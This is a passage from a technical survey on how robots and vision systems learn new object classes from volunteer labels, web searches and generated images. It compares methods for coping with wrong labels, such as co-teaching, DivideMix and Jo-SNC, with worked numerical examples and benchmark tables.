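Combining several volunteers' answers can reduce errors. If each volunteer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But mistakes about similar species are rarely independent. If 60% of volunteers take a slender mongoose for a banded one, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely. The 97% is an average over easy and difficult species, so it is a poor guide to how well volunteers tell one mongoose from another.

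Human errors also distort the measured accuracy of the systems. When the experts in the Gorongosa study rechecked confident predictions that contradicted the volunteers' labels, they found most of the predictions correct. One picture labelled "warthog" showed only a vervet monkey in a corner, which the system had identified. Volunteers had also labelled a distant hartebeest "unknown antelope". An evaluation that treats such labels as the truth counts correct predictions as mistakes, and a system trained on them learns to repeat the volunteers' errors.

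## The web as the source of labels and training images

A robot can search the web for labels and training images even when nobody is home to answer its questions. Reverse image search takes a picture and returns a name, such as "hammer" for the rejected picture from the kitchen counter. To get training images, the robot can search for a name by keyword. Training on the pictures this returns, with the search word as their label, is called web supervision.

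If a keyword search for "hammer" also returns a picture of a nail, one training image among many has the wrong label. If reverse image search names the hammer "mallet", the robot downloads hundreds of pictures of real mallets and learns the wrong class. A person can prevent this by checking that one word, which takes far less time than labelling pictures. Mancini and colleagues included this check in their web-aided robot.

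### How DeepNNO scores and rejects images

The robot uses DeepNNO, a version of the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm whose network goes on learning as new classes arrive. It gives class k the score

pₖ(x) = exp(−½ ‖φ(x) − μₖ‖)

where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x and μₖ is the class mean. The score is 1 at the mean, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.37 at a distance of 2. If no class scores above a threshold θ, the image counts as unknown. The original algorithm treats every score beyond its radius as zero, which would give a network nothing to learn from when an image lies far from its own class. An exponential never quite reaches zero, so training can still pull such an image closer.

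The threshold adjusts itself during training. After each batch of images, DeepNNO looks at the scores that the images received for their correct classes and computes

new θ = (t × θ + p̄) / (t + 1)

where t is the number of earlier updates and p̄ is a weighted average of those scores. An image that the current threshold would wrongly reject counts three times as much as one that it accepts. Suppose θ is 0.5 after nine updates, and a batch contains two mugs with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 for "mug". The weighted average is (0.7 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.4, so θ falls to 0.49. With equal weights it would have stayed at 0.5. The extra weight makes the system more reluctant to reject known objects.

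To limit forgetting, DeepNNO has a replay memory of 2,000 images. When new classes need room, it discards the stored images farthest from their class mean. The stored images make up 40% of every training batch, so the old classes stay represented even when there are many new images. A distillation loss also penalises the distance between the old and new networks' feature vectors for the same image. In tests, accuracy dropped significantly without this loss, but giving it too much weight made the network learn new classes poorly.

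In a test on CIFAR-100 with only known classes, DeepNNO beat the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm by more than 16 points on average and by more than 20 after the last classes were added. Its accuracy was close to that of a version that never rejects an object as unknown, so the threshold rarely rejected known objects in this test.

### From an unknown object to a new class

When DeepNNO flags an object as unknown, the robot sends the picture to Google's image search, which returns the closest keyword. A blurred picture or an unusual angle can lead to a wrong keyword, so a person checks the keyword and corrects it if necessary. The software then downloads pictures for that keyword, and DeepNNO trains on them together with the stored images of old classes. Mancini and colleagues call the pipeline semi-automatic because of the human check, and they leave wrong keywords to future work.

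One experiment measured the effect of web pictures on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes known and 50 unknown. The network first learned 20 classes from the data set's own images, then learned each later class from about 2,000 pictures downloaded from Google, Yahoo and Bing. The web-trained DeepNNO was 3.5 points more accurate than the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm on average, and more than 5 points after the last step. With the data set's own images, DeepNNO's lead was 9 points on average and almost 15 at the end. If the baseline was the same in both comparisons, using web pictures lowered accuracy by about 5.5 points on average and about 10 by the end, even though CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

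DeepNNO's lead over the older algorithm is weak evidence about the value of web images, because DeepNNO kept updating its features while the older algorithm's features stayed frozen. The comparison between web images and the data set's own images is more informative. Neither comparison tested reverse image search, since the downloads apparently started from the correct class names.

Web pictures helped less on Core50, a collection of video frames showing household objects from the point of view of the person handling them. Both versions of DeepNNO still beat the older algorithm, but by a smaller margin. Mancini and colleagues attribute this to a domain gap, meaning that such frames look different from typical web photographs. For example, a web shop might show a mug upright on a white background, while a robot's camera might capture it from above, half hidden by a plate and in poor light.

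They also tried the whole cycle on a Yumi, a two-armed industrial robot, fitted with a Kinect camera. The robot used Faster R-CNN to find objects on its table and DeepNNO to classify them. It flagged a red hammer as unknown, and the hammer then became a new class. They did not measure accuracy, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together but not how often they would.

### Learning from web pictures before 2019

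Researchers had been training on search results for years, usually for classes chosen in advance. Chen, Shrivastava and Gupta (2013) described NEIL, a program that ran day and night, collecting images from the internet and labelling objects in them. It also looked for relationships between classes, such as a wheel being part of a car, and used these to help with the labelling. They reported that after two and a half months on 200 processor cores, NEIL covered 1,152 kinds of objects and 1,034 kinds of scenes, and had labelled more than 400,000 examples.

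Deep networks need many more images than that, and a random selection from the web does not work well. In *Webly Supervised Learning of Convolutional Networks*, Chen and Gupta (2015) tried to train a network on about five million Google results for roughly 7,000 random noun phrases, but the training did not converge. Many of the phrases had no clear visual meaning. Their successful method used about 1,500 ordinary categories. The network first learned from roughly 600 Google results per category, which were mostly correct but unvaried. It then trained on photos from Flickr, which look more like everyday life but have much less reliable tags.

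A Google search for "iphone" mostly returns pictures of the phone, but Flickr users also use it as a tag for pictures taken with one, which can show anything. To keep such pictures from undoing what the network had learned, Chen and Gupta used the Google-trained network to measure which categories look alike. In the second stage, each picture counted partly as an example of the categories that resemble its tag, so a wrong tag had less influence.

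The resulting network did better than one pretrained on ImageNet when both were adapted to PASCAL VOC 2012. Its training could still have depended indirectly on human labels if the search engine used networks trained with them. Chen and Gupta therefore repeated the work with search results saved in March 2013, before image search used such networks, and found comparable performance.

*WebVision Database* (2017) collected 2.4 million images by searching Google and Flickr for the same 1,000 concepts as ImageNet. This made it easier to compare web labels with human ones, because researchers could train one network on the search results and another on ImageNet's human labels for the same classes.

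### Choosing what to search for

Class names may not be the best search terms. *Internet Explorer* (Li, Brown and colleagues, 2023) instead starts from a collection of unlabelled pictures, such as photographs of pets, and learns which searches return useful images.

The system picks a noun from a dictionary of 146,347 and has a language model add a descriptive word, so that "duck" might become "baby duck". It downloads the top 100 Google results and rates each image by its average similarity to the 15 most similar pictures in the target collection. It adds the higher-rated half to the training set and uses the ratings to choose its next searches. If "golden retriever" returned relevant pictures, the system raises its estimate of how relevant the results for "labrador retriever" will be, since the two have similar definitions. After a few rounds, it spends 80% of its searches on the 250 most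 promising nouns.

Unlike most web supervision, this method never uses the search word as a label. It trains the network by contrastive learning, as in category discovery, so a picture with a misleading caption does no harm as long as it resembles the target pictures. The drawback is that it produces better features, not a finished classifier. To evaluate the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them with the target collection's correct labels.

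| Features | Birds | Pets | Food | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 39.9% | 85.3% | 78.3% | 52.5% |
| After searching only for class names | 47.1% | 85.7% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| Internet Explorer, given the class names | 62.8% | 90.8% | 84.6% | 54.5% |
| CLIP | 57.1% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 44.9% |

Internet Explorer needed about a million downloads and 30 to 40 hours on one graphics card for each collection, while CLIP had learned from 400 million images. Even without the class names, the system reached 54.4% on birds, more than searching for the names alone achieved. Much of this came from the descriptive words, which make the search results more varied.

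Li and colleagues also tested whether they could simply search with pictures and download whatever looked similar. With a million images from the same source, LAION-5B, this gave worse features than searching with words (81.6% against 87.0% on pets in a slightly different test). Their explanation is that the system learns little from near-copies of pictures it already has. Searching with pictures also depends on an existing network to judge similarity, which may represent a newly released phone badly. Searching with words still works in that case because the pages that show the phone also name it.

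### Web pictures compared with hand-labelled ones

In *From Categories to Classifiers*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) studied name-only continual learning, in which a system receives the names of new classes at each step but no pictures. Their method searches Google, Bing, Flickr and DuckDuckGo for each name, downloads the results and trains a classifier on them without any human checking.

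The first experiment compared the downloads with hand-labelled training sets, using a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The first three rows of the table show results from training only a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, and the last two show results from training the whole network.

| Training images | Aircraft | Flowers | Pets | Cars | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
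| Frozen network, hand-labelled | 38.5% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 56.3% | 46.2% |
| Frozen network, top 10 results per search engine | 18.3% | 64.3% | 82.0% | 34.3% | 36.4% |
| Frozen network, all web results | 57.5% | 85.7% | 91.7% | 62.1% | 56.1% |
| Whole network trained, hand-labelled | 76.6% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 70.4% |
| Whole network trained, all web results | 94.8% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 69.9% |

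In equal numbers, web images were clearly worse, but they caught up because there were 15 to 50 times as many of them. For cars, however, the frozen network did better with only the top 200 results from each search engine (67.8%) than with all of them (62.1%).

Some of the large gain on aircraft might come from copies of test photographs among the downloads, since benchmark pictures often come from the web. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates of the test images from their web pictures. Training on 139,000 of the remaining pictures still raised CLIP's accuracy on aircraft from 64.9% to 82.7%, so a substantial gain seems to be real.

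In the continual tests, Prabhu and colleagues had only two to three times as many web pictures as hand-labelled ones, and the advantage of web pictures disappeared. When CIFAR-100's classes arrived ten at a time, accuracy averaged over the steps was 38.7% with web pictures and 43.2% with the data set's own. On ten everyday categories photographed over several years, it was 65.3% with web pictures and 70.0% with hand-labelled ones. The choice of classifier mattered more than the source of the pictures. Assigning each image to the class of its most similar web picture, with no training, raised the CIFAR-100 figure from 38.7% to 59.8%.

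The method's main advantage is speed. Downloading, feature extraction and training took 32 minutes for all 100 classes, and each experiment cost less than $15 in computing. By comparison, labelling 30,000 images for the collection of everyday categories had cost $4,500. The web also served as a kind of replay memory. Most download links stay valid for years, so the system could reuse every image it had found so far and didn't have to choose which ones to keep.

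Prabhu and colleagues also built a test of 39 classes from product trends, from the PlayStation 2 in 2000 to face masks in 2020. Their system learned the classes in yearly steps and reached 78.6% with the most-similar-picture rule, compared with 62.9% for CLIP without further training. The test pictures also came from the web, so this result does not reflect the domain gap that a robot would face.

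Most photographs contain more than one object, which makes web supervision harder. For *Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 290,000 pictures by searching for one or several of COCO's 80 classes at a time, for example "person, car, bus". For the average class, only 46% of the labels from these searches were correct. Xu and colleagues' network, which corrects some labels during training, reached a mean average precision of 71.4% on COCO's hand-labelled images, compared with 64.6% for the network it builds on. It reached 68.6% with only a fifth of the pictures, so quantity helped much less than in Prabhu and colleagues' first tests.

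### Pictures generated from a class name

A system can use an image generator to make pictures of a hammer instead of searching for them. It can make any number of pictures, each labelled with the name in the request. *Regularized Training with Generated Datasets for Name-Only Transfer of Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses 64 generated images per class to adapt CLIP to a list of names.

A generator learns what a hammer looks like from web pictures, so a system could also train on those pictures directly. Geng and colleagues compared the two options using Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose training data, LAION-2B, was public. They searched LAION-2B for pictures whose captions contained a class name or were close to one in meaning. Training on 139,000 generated pictures raised CLIP's accuracy on aircraft from 64.9% to 68.7%, but the same number of real pictures raised it far more. On all five collections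 they tested, real pictures did at least as well as generated ones, and generated pictures sometimes lowered accuracy. Some generated pictures had blurred details, and others got the features of a class wrong, such as the shape of a particular aircraft.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) found in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* that newer generators widen this gap, even though their pictures look much more realistic. They had each of 13 open generators make 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a new network on each generator's pictures. The table shows four of the generators.

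| Source of training pictures | Year | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new pictures from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The last column suggests why. Newer generators follow a request closely, and if the request is just "hammer", they tend to produce a sharp, centred hammer on a plain or blurred background. A network easily learns to recognise such pictures but learns little from them about hammers in a messy drawer. Adamkiewicz and colleagues confirmed that the generated pictures covered less of the variety found in real ones.

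Detailed prompts helped, especially with the newest generators. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues got these prompts by having a language model describe real training photographs, which a robot that knows only a class's name doesn't have. Fine textures remained unrealistic whatever the prompt. Converting all the pictures to depth maps, which show shapes but no textures, narrowed the gap between generated and real training pictures.

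These networks were trained only on the generated pictures, so the figures are probably worse than for a pretrained network that only needs to add one class. Search also takes much less time and computing power than generation. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that generating 150,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion would take 32 hours on eight powerful graphics cards, while their system downloaded that many in about 15 minutes with an ordinary processor.

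### Ambiguous words, unfamiliar views and rare classes

The word "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, so an image search for it may return both. Suppose half the downloaded images show birds, with feature vectors near 0 on a line, and half show machines, with feature vectors near 10. The class mean is then about 5, and a system that accepts only images within 2 of the mean rejects both birds and machines. Prabhu and colleagues had the same problem with "snapdragon", which is both a flower and a brand of computer chip. They added the general subject to every search, as in "snapdragon flower". This works well for a list of flowers, but a robot that has just found an unknown object needs a person or another system to tell it the subject.

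The robot could discard downloads that look nothing like its own picture of the object. Internet Explorer's similarity rating does this using a whole collection of pictures, and one picture may not be enough. When Li and colleagues rated downloads by their similarity to the single closest target picture, instead of their average similarity to the 15 closest, a few odd pictures in the food collection led the system to favour zebras and books.

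The domain gap is harder to remove, because even correct search results can show the wrong view. Chen and Gupta cite a finding that more than 40% of the cars in Google's results were photographed at an angle of 45 degrees. In Prabhu and colleagues' tests, web pictures of buses showed the outside, while most of the test pictures showed the inside. Because "bus" was one of ten classes, this mismatch alone lowered accuracy by up to ten points. More pictures of the outside would not have helped. A search for sketches returned careful line drawings, but the test contained quick scribbles.

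When Prabhu and colleagues removed duplicates and likely errors, about 30% of their downloads, accuracy stayed the same. They conclude that pictures of the wrong kind were a bigger problem than wrong labels, at least in those collections. Several remedies address this mismatch between downloaded and target pictures. Chen and Gupta use Flickr in their second stage because amateur photographs are closer to what people see every day. Prabhu and colleagues add words such as "cartoon" to the search when they know the style of the test pictures. Internet Explorer always trains on a mixture of downloads and target pictures. Mancini and colleagues suggest domain adaptation, a family of methods that make features from two kinds of images more alike.

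The web has few pictures of some classes. Prabhu and colleagues warn that their approach may not suit specialised fields such as medicine, where privacy rules limit what hospitals can share. Li and colleagues had to write special search phrases to find satellite images, and the downloads raised accuracy by only two points. Searching for related classes can improve the features, as with the retrievers, but it does not supply examples of the rare class itself. An image generator trained on the same web is unlikely to supply them either. For an object specific to one household, such as a particular person's cup, the web may have many pictures of similar cups but none of that one, so the robot has to learn it from its own camera.

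## What wrong labels do to a new class

People, web searches and a system's own clusters all produce some wrong labels, which researchers call label noise. A few errors may do little harm to a known class with thousands of checked images. But a new class may have only the images the system has just collected, so errors among them can have a large effect on what the system learns.

### Kinds and rates of label noise

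Suppose the robot can already recognize spatulas and searches the web for pictures of ladles. Some of the downloads show spatulas, so their correct label is on the robot's list of classes. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) calls this closed-set noise. Other downloads show bowls of soup, a class the robot hasn't learned. This is open-set noise, and the robot can't correct it by switching to another label on its list. It may also learn to label soup as a ladle instead of "unknown".

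Both kinds of error can be random or systematic. If thirty wrong pictures show thirty different things, their effects partly cancel out. If all thirty show spatulas, perhaps because shops sell spatulas in a set with the new object, they all pull the learned class toward spatulas.

The mix of errors varies between collections. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, checked three random samples of 2,000 pictures from mini-WebVision, which contains Google results for 50 classes. They found that 70.3% of the labels were correct, 24.4% of the pictures showed none of the listed classes and 5.3% belonged to another listed class. In Clothing1M, a million pictures from online shops, all the errors are swaps between listed classes, according to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*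 (2022). *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) puts the collection's error rate at about 38%.

Human checking reduces the errors but doesn't remove them. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, give an error rate of about 8% for ANIMAL-10N, a dataset of easily confused animals that 15 people sorted from search results. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found errors in test sets too, by using an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showing each flagged image to five people. These checks confirmed errors in 0.5% of CIFAR-10's test images, 5.9% of CIFAR-100's and 5.8% of ImageNet's validation images, and most of the errors were systematic. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked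 the images the algorithm passed.

A complete relabelling of ImageNet's validation set gives a higher rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to this relabelling and 15.7% according to an earlier one. For 14% of images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right. Relabelling can also introduce errors. Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked images that the newer relabelling had not assigned to any class and found that 37% of them did show one of the 1,000 classes.

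Networks learn systematic labelling errors from their training data. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) studied 1,894 ImageNet images for which annotators had replaced the single original label with a different one. EVA-02, the most accurate ImageNet-trained network in their test, gave the corrected label for only 26.8% of these images. InternVL3.5, a language model that also accepts images, gave it for 39.0%, even though it was much less accurate than EVA-02 on single-label images whose original label was correct (71%, compared with 96%). EVA-02 had apparently learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

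### How wrong images move a class mean

Suppose the feature vectors of ladles truly centre on 0 on a line and those of spatulas on 4. If 30% of the robot's "ladle" pictures show spatulas, the mean it learns for ladles is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

The boundary between the two classes lies halfway between their means, so it moves from 2 to 2.6. If the Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm's radius τ is 2, the robot should accept everything from −2 to 2 as a ladle. With the wrong mean, it accepts everything from −0.8 to 2.6. It now rejects ladles below −0.8, the ones least like spatulas, and mistakes spatulas between 2 and 2.6 for ladles.

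If each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the share of ladles the robot recognises falls from 95% to 78%, and the share of spatulas it mistakes for ladles rises from 2% to 8%.

Errors on both sides of the class shift the mean less. If 15% of the pictures lie near 4 and another 15% near −4, the mean stays at 0. But if the system sets the radius from the spread of the images, these errors enlarge it. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 2.4, so a radius of two standard deviations grows from 2 to 4.8, and the robot accepts many unknown objects as ladles.

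### Why networks learn easy patterns first

A network that trains for long enough can fit wrong labels as well as correct ones. If a picture of a spatula is labelled "ladle", the network may learn to output "ladle" based on a detail that occurs only in that picture, such as a scratch on the handle. This is called memorisation, and it improves accuracy on the training images but not on new ones.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains this by how the effects of training images add up. Suppose 100 pictures are labelled "ladle", but 30 of them show unrelated things. The 70 correct pictures all strengthen the connection between a deep round bowl and the word "ladle", while the 30 wrong ones each change the network in a different way, so they have little combined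 effect at first. Once the network classifies the real ladles well, their losses are small and the wrong pictures account for most of the remaining loss, so training starts to fit those too.

Sun and colleagues observed this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which they had deliberately changed some labels. During ordinary training, the network at first assigned more and more of the mislabelled images to their true classes. Later, its accuracy on them fell almost to zero because it had memorised the wrong labels. In another test, with 20% of labels swapped at random, the network ended with 35% accuracy on new images, while Sun and colleagues' method, Jo-SNC, reached 65%.

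This explanation depends on the errors having little in common. If all thirty wrong pictures show spatulas, they share a pattern too, and the network may learn that pattern as early as the bowl's.

### Web errors compared with random errors

In most experiments on label noise, researchers swap labels at random. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the results also apply to web images. The team collected 212,588 images, mostly from Google searches for class names, and three to five people checked each label. The team then replaced between 0 and 80% of the images in two standard training sets with wrongly labelled web images. For comparison, they made versions with the same error rates by randomly changing the labels of the original images.

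They tested ordinary training and their own method, MentorMix, which gives more weight to images with a small loss and blends pairs of images and their labels, an existing technique called mixup. For example, it might train on a picture that is 70% ladle and 30% fork, with a label in the same proportions. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten error rates. Mini-ImageNet contains 100 ordinary classes, and "pretrained" means the network had already learned from ImageNet.

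| Training set and network | Random errors, ordinary training | Random errors, MentorMix | Web errors, ordinary training | Web errors, MentorMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 70.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% |
| Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 67.7% | 77.7% | 83.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3% | 84.2% | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Cars, pretrained | 70.0% | 78.2% | 82.4% | 86.9% |

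Web errors did less harm than random ones in three of the four tests, probably because a wrong search result often still resembles the class. The exception was Mini-ImageNet with a pretrained network, which is weak evidence because the network had already learned those classes from ImageNet. But web errors were harder to overcome. When the network was trained on Mini-ImageNet from scratch, MentorMix gained 12.6 points with random errors and only 2.1 with web errors.

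With random errors, accuracy on new images peaked early and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. With web errors it fell much less, and hardly at all on cars, so the networks didn't clearly learn correct patterns before memorising the errors. Stopping the training early, a common defence, may therefore do little against web errors.

*An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise* (Albert, Valmadre and colleagues, 2024) used the Mini-ImageNet part of this benchmark with smaller pictures and confirmed that removing web errors brings only a moderate gain. Discarding exactly the wrong images raised accuracy from 56.9% to 60.2% when 20% of the images were wrong, and from 38.5% to 46.2% when 80% were.

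However, they showed that better methods can do more than discard errors. The strongest version of their system, PLS-LSA+, reached 66.5% and 52.0% at the same error rates, compared with 57.3% and 38.5% for mixup alone. It uses two networks, pretrains without labels, and gives new labels to some of the wrong images. Web errors are therefore easier to overcome than the 2019 results suggested.

### Selecting images by their loss

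Many defences against wrong labels rely on networks learning easy patterns first. Early in training, a mislabelled image tends to have a high loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the image's label. Small-loss selection discards such images before the network memorises them.

Co-teaching, published in 2018, trains two networks together to limit the effect of wrong labels. In each batch, each network picks the images with the smallest losses, and the other network trains on them. If a batch has ten pictures labeled "ladle" and the researchers expect 30% of the labels to be wrong, each network passes on seven. A real ladle that a network gives a 0.9 probability of being a ladle has a loss of 0.11. A mislabeled spatula given a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so it is much more likely to be left out. A network that selected its own training images would reinforce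 its early mistakes. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so they can correct each other.

Co-teaching needs an estimate of the error rate and removes the same share of every batch. In the example, it would remove three good pictures from a batch without errors and leave at least two errors in a batch with five.

DivideMix (2020) avoids both problems. Before each pass through the data, it computes the loss of every training image and fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for images whose labels are probably correct and one for those whose labels are probably wrong. For example, the first curve might have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 and cover 70% of the images, while the second has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with a loss of 0.7 would then have a 96% chance of being correctly labeled, and one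 with a loss of 1.0 would have a 9% chance.

DivideMix keeps the labels that are probably correct. It treats the other images as unlabelled, and its two networks guess new labels for them. This works well for a spatula mislabelled as a ladle, but a bowl of soup fits none of the classes on the list, so any label the networks guess for it is wrong. This may be why DivideMix does poorly on label errors from the web. In results that Albert and colleagues collected for Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, it was only 0.3 to 2.6 points better than mixup.

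Later methods treat the two kinds of error separately. *EvidentialMix* (2020) divides the losses into groups for clean, swapped and off-list images. Sun and colleagues' Jo-SNC does this in four steps:

- It makes two altered versions of each image and compares the network's predictions with the label. If the label agrees with the predictions for the image or for its nearest neighbours in feature space, the image counts as clean.
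- If an image isn't clean and the predictions for its two versions differ widely, it counts as off-list. Otherwise it counts as swapped.
- For a swapped image, the network trains on several likely classes instead of committing to one.
- For an off-list image, the network only learns some classes that the image does not belong to. For example, it can learn that a bowl of soup isn't a fork without having to decide what it is.

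In a test with many random errors, simply discarding the off-list images gave 59.9% accuracy, and using them in this way gave 62.7%.

### Filtering with pretrained features

Another approach is to check the labels with a network that was not trained on them. *CLIPCleaner* (2024) uses CLIP to compute how well each image matches the name of every class. If CLIP gives a picture labeled "ladle" a probability of 0.8 for "spatula" and 0.1 for "ladle", the system can discard the picture before training starts. The main weakness is that CLIP must already recognize the class, and it may have learned the same mistakes from web captions.

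Some filters need no class names. *TopoFilter* (2020), as Sun and colleagues describe it, connects images that are close together in feature space. For each class, it keeps the largest connected group and drops isolated images. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) trains a network on the noisy collection first without the labels, then with them. This improved the network's accuracy and its ability to detect wrong labels.

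A filter that finds errors better does not always produce a better classifier. In 2024, Albert and colleagues trained a network without labels and used a linear classifier on its features to separate correct pictures from wrong ones. When 20% of the pictures were wrong, this filter detected errors better than a loss-based one, but training on the pictures it kept gave lower accuracy (58.6% versus 59.5%).

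The feature filter often discarded correct pictures of an object on a plain black or white background because their features resembled those of other pictures with plain backgrounds, even when those showed different objects. Such pictures are easy to learn from, and losing them hurt the classifier. The loss-based filter kept most of them, so Albert and colleagues switched between the two filters after every pass through the data. In a more complete system, accuracy was 62.3% with the loss-based filter, 63.0% with the feature filter and 64.2% with both.

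### Results on web data in 2026

The table compares methods on mini-WebVision and on web pictures of aircraft, birds and cars, where at least 25% of the labels are wrong. All the mini-WebVision results come from the same type of network.

| Method | Year | mini-WebVision | Average for aircraft, birds and cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 61.9% |
| Co-teaching | 2018 | 63.6% | 80.4% |
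| DivideMix | 2020 | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| PLS-LSA+ | 2024 | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| CA2C | 2025 | – | 86.4% |
| Jo-SNC | 2026 | 82.6% | 87.1% |

Jo-SNC has the highest figures, but its lead on mini-WebVision depends on the network. With ResNet50, PLS-LSA+ did better, reaching 83.2% to Jo-SNC's 82.3%. Better general training also explains part of the progress. Albert and colleagues got 78.0% on mini-WebVision with mixup alone, slightly more than DivideMix had reached in 2020.

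Changing only the loss function is simpler but less effective. The best loss in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reached 72.2% on WebVision and 70.0% on Clothing1M. Having some correctly labelled images can help considerably. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 80.2% on Clothing1M for a method that uses such images to correct the other labels. Jiang and colleagues' MentorMix reached 74.3% without them.

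Large pretrained networks still need protection from wrong labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found that selecting which images to train on improved a simple classifier that uses CLIP features. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by adjusting the text that describes each class. Prompt tuning tolerates some wrong labels, but its accuracy drops sharply when there are many.

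### Why new classes are the hardest case

Most of these methods assume thousands of training images, while a new class may start with five. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the chance that more than half of the five are wrong is 16%. With fifty images, it is about 0.1%.

*Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej and colleagues, 2022) points out that small-loss selection is unreliable with so few images. It suggests replacing the class mean with a statistic less sensitive to outliers, such as a median or a mean that gives less weight to images far from the others.

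Suppose images of three ladles lie at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and an image of a spatula mislabelled as a ladle lies at 4. The ordinary mean is 1.0 and the median is 0.25. For the weighted mean, the system computes each image's average distance a to the other three and gives it a weight proportional to exp(−a). The spatula's average distance is 4, while those of the ladles are 2, 1.67 and 1.67. The spatula gets only 3% of the total weight, and the weighted mean is 0.19. This method works if the correct images form the largest group. If three of the four images showed spatulas, the spatulas would get most of the weight.

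A new class also lacks trusted examples. The robot may have only its own photograph of the object, taken from one angle. People could check some of the downloaded images. Albert and colleagues found that 100 human-labelled images were enough to train a good version of their feature filter, but labelling 100 images is a lot to ask of someone at home.

Rare but genuine views are also a problem because they look like errors. Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm flagged a correctly labelled aeroplane photographed from inside the cockpit and a sewing machine with only a small part visible. Guo examined 1,833 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and found that 61% had a wrong label. Such failures are therefore a useful warning, but discarding all of these images would also remove the 39% with correct labels.

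Losing a few pictures of a known class may not matter, but with a new class, a filter can remove the very pictures that would correct the robot's estimate of the class. In the example with a mean of 1.2, suppose the robot discards every picture more than 2 from that mean. This removes 79% of the spatulas but also 21% of the genuine ladles, nearly all from the side away from the spatulas. The mean of the remaining pictures is 0.6. If the robot then filters the full set of pictures again, this time around 0.6, it recovers many of the lost ladles and the mean falls to about 0.2. But if most of the pictures had been spatulas, repeated filtering could have moved the mean towards them instead.

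Errors can also last beyond the round in which they occur. If a mislabelled image enters the replay memory, the robot trains on it again whenever it learns another class. *May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) studies label noise in incremental learning and finds small-loss selection inadequate there. Its method changes how the system replays stored images, using forgetting to keep mislabelled images distinct from correct ones. It also chooses which images to store in a way that keeps more mislabelled ones out.

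### Skewed, tampered and generated pictures

A web collection can misrepresent a class even if every label is correct. Suppose the robot searches in English for "wedding dress" and 90% of the results show white dresses, with features near 0, while 10% show red ones, with features near 3. The class mean is about 0.3, so with a radius of 2 the robot rejects a typical red wedding dress as unknown. With equal numbers of white and red dresses, the mean would be about 1.5 and the robot would accept typical dresses of both colors.

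The same can happen with people and places. If results for "nurse" mostly show women, the network may use gender as evidence of the job. If results for "kitchen" mostly come from wealthy countries, the network may fail to recognise kitchens elsewhere. Xu and colleagues list search-engine bias and errors that depend on the search language as remaining problems with their web data, but do not measure them. Label-error filters can make the skew worse by removing rarer pictures, which have higher losses and lie farther from the mean. Searching in several languages can make the results more varied, and testing each group separately can show what is still missing.

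Someone might also tamper with web data by publishing pictures with misleading text or altering pictures that a system is likely to collect. Such errors can be systematic and easy to learn, so small-loss selection may keep them. A new class is especially vulnerable because a few pictures can make up much of its training data. Using several independent sources limits the influence of any one. Once a person has checked a picture, the system should keep that exact file or a digital fingerprint of it, because the picture behind a link can change.

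AI-generated pictures can enter a collection without any bad intent. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell real photographs from pictures made with Midjourney. On difficult cases chosen by Pavão, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Human checkers are therefore unlikely to remove all such pictures. Pavão calls AI-generated pictures pervasive online but does not measure their share of search results, so their effect on web supervision is hard to judge.

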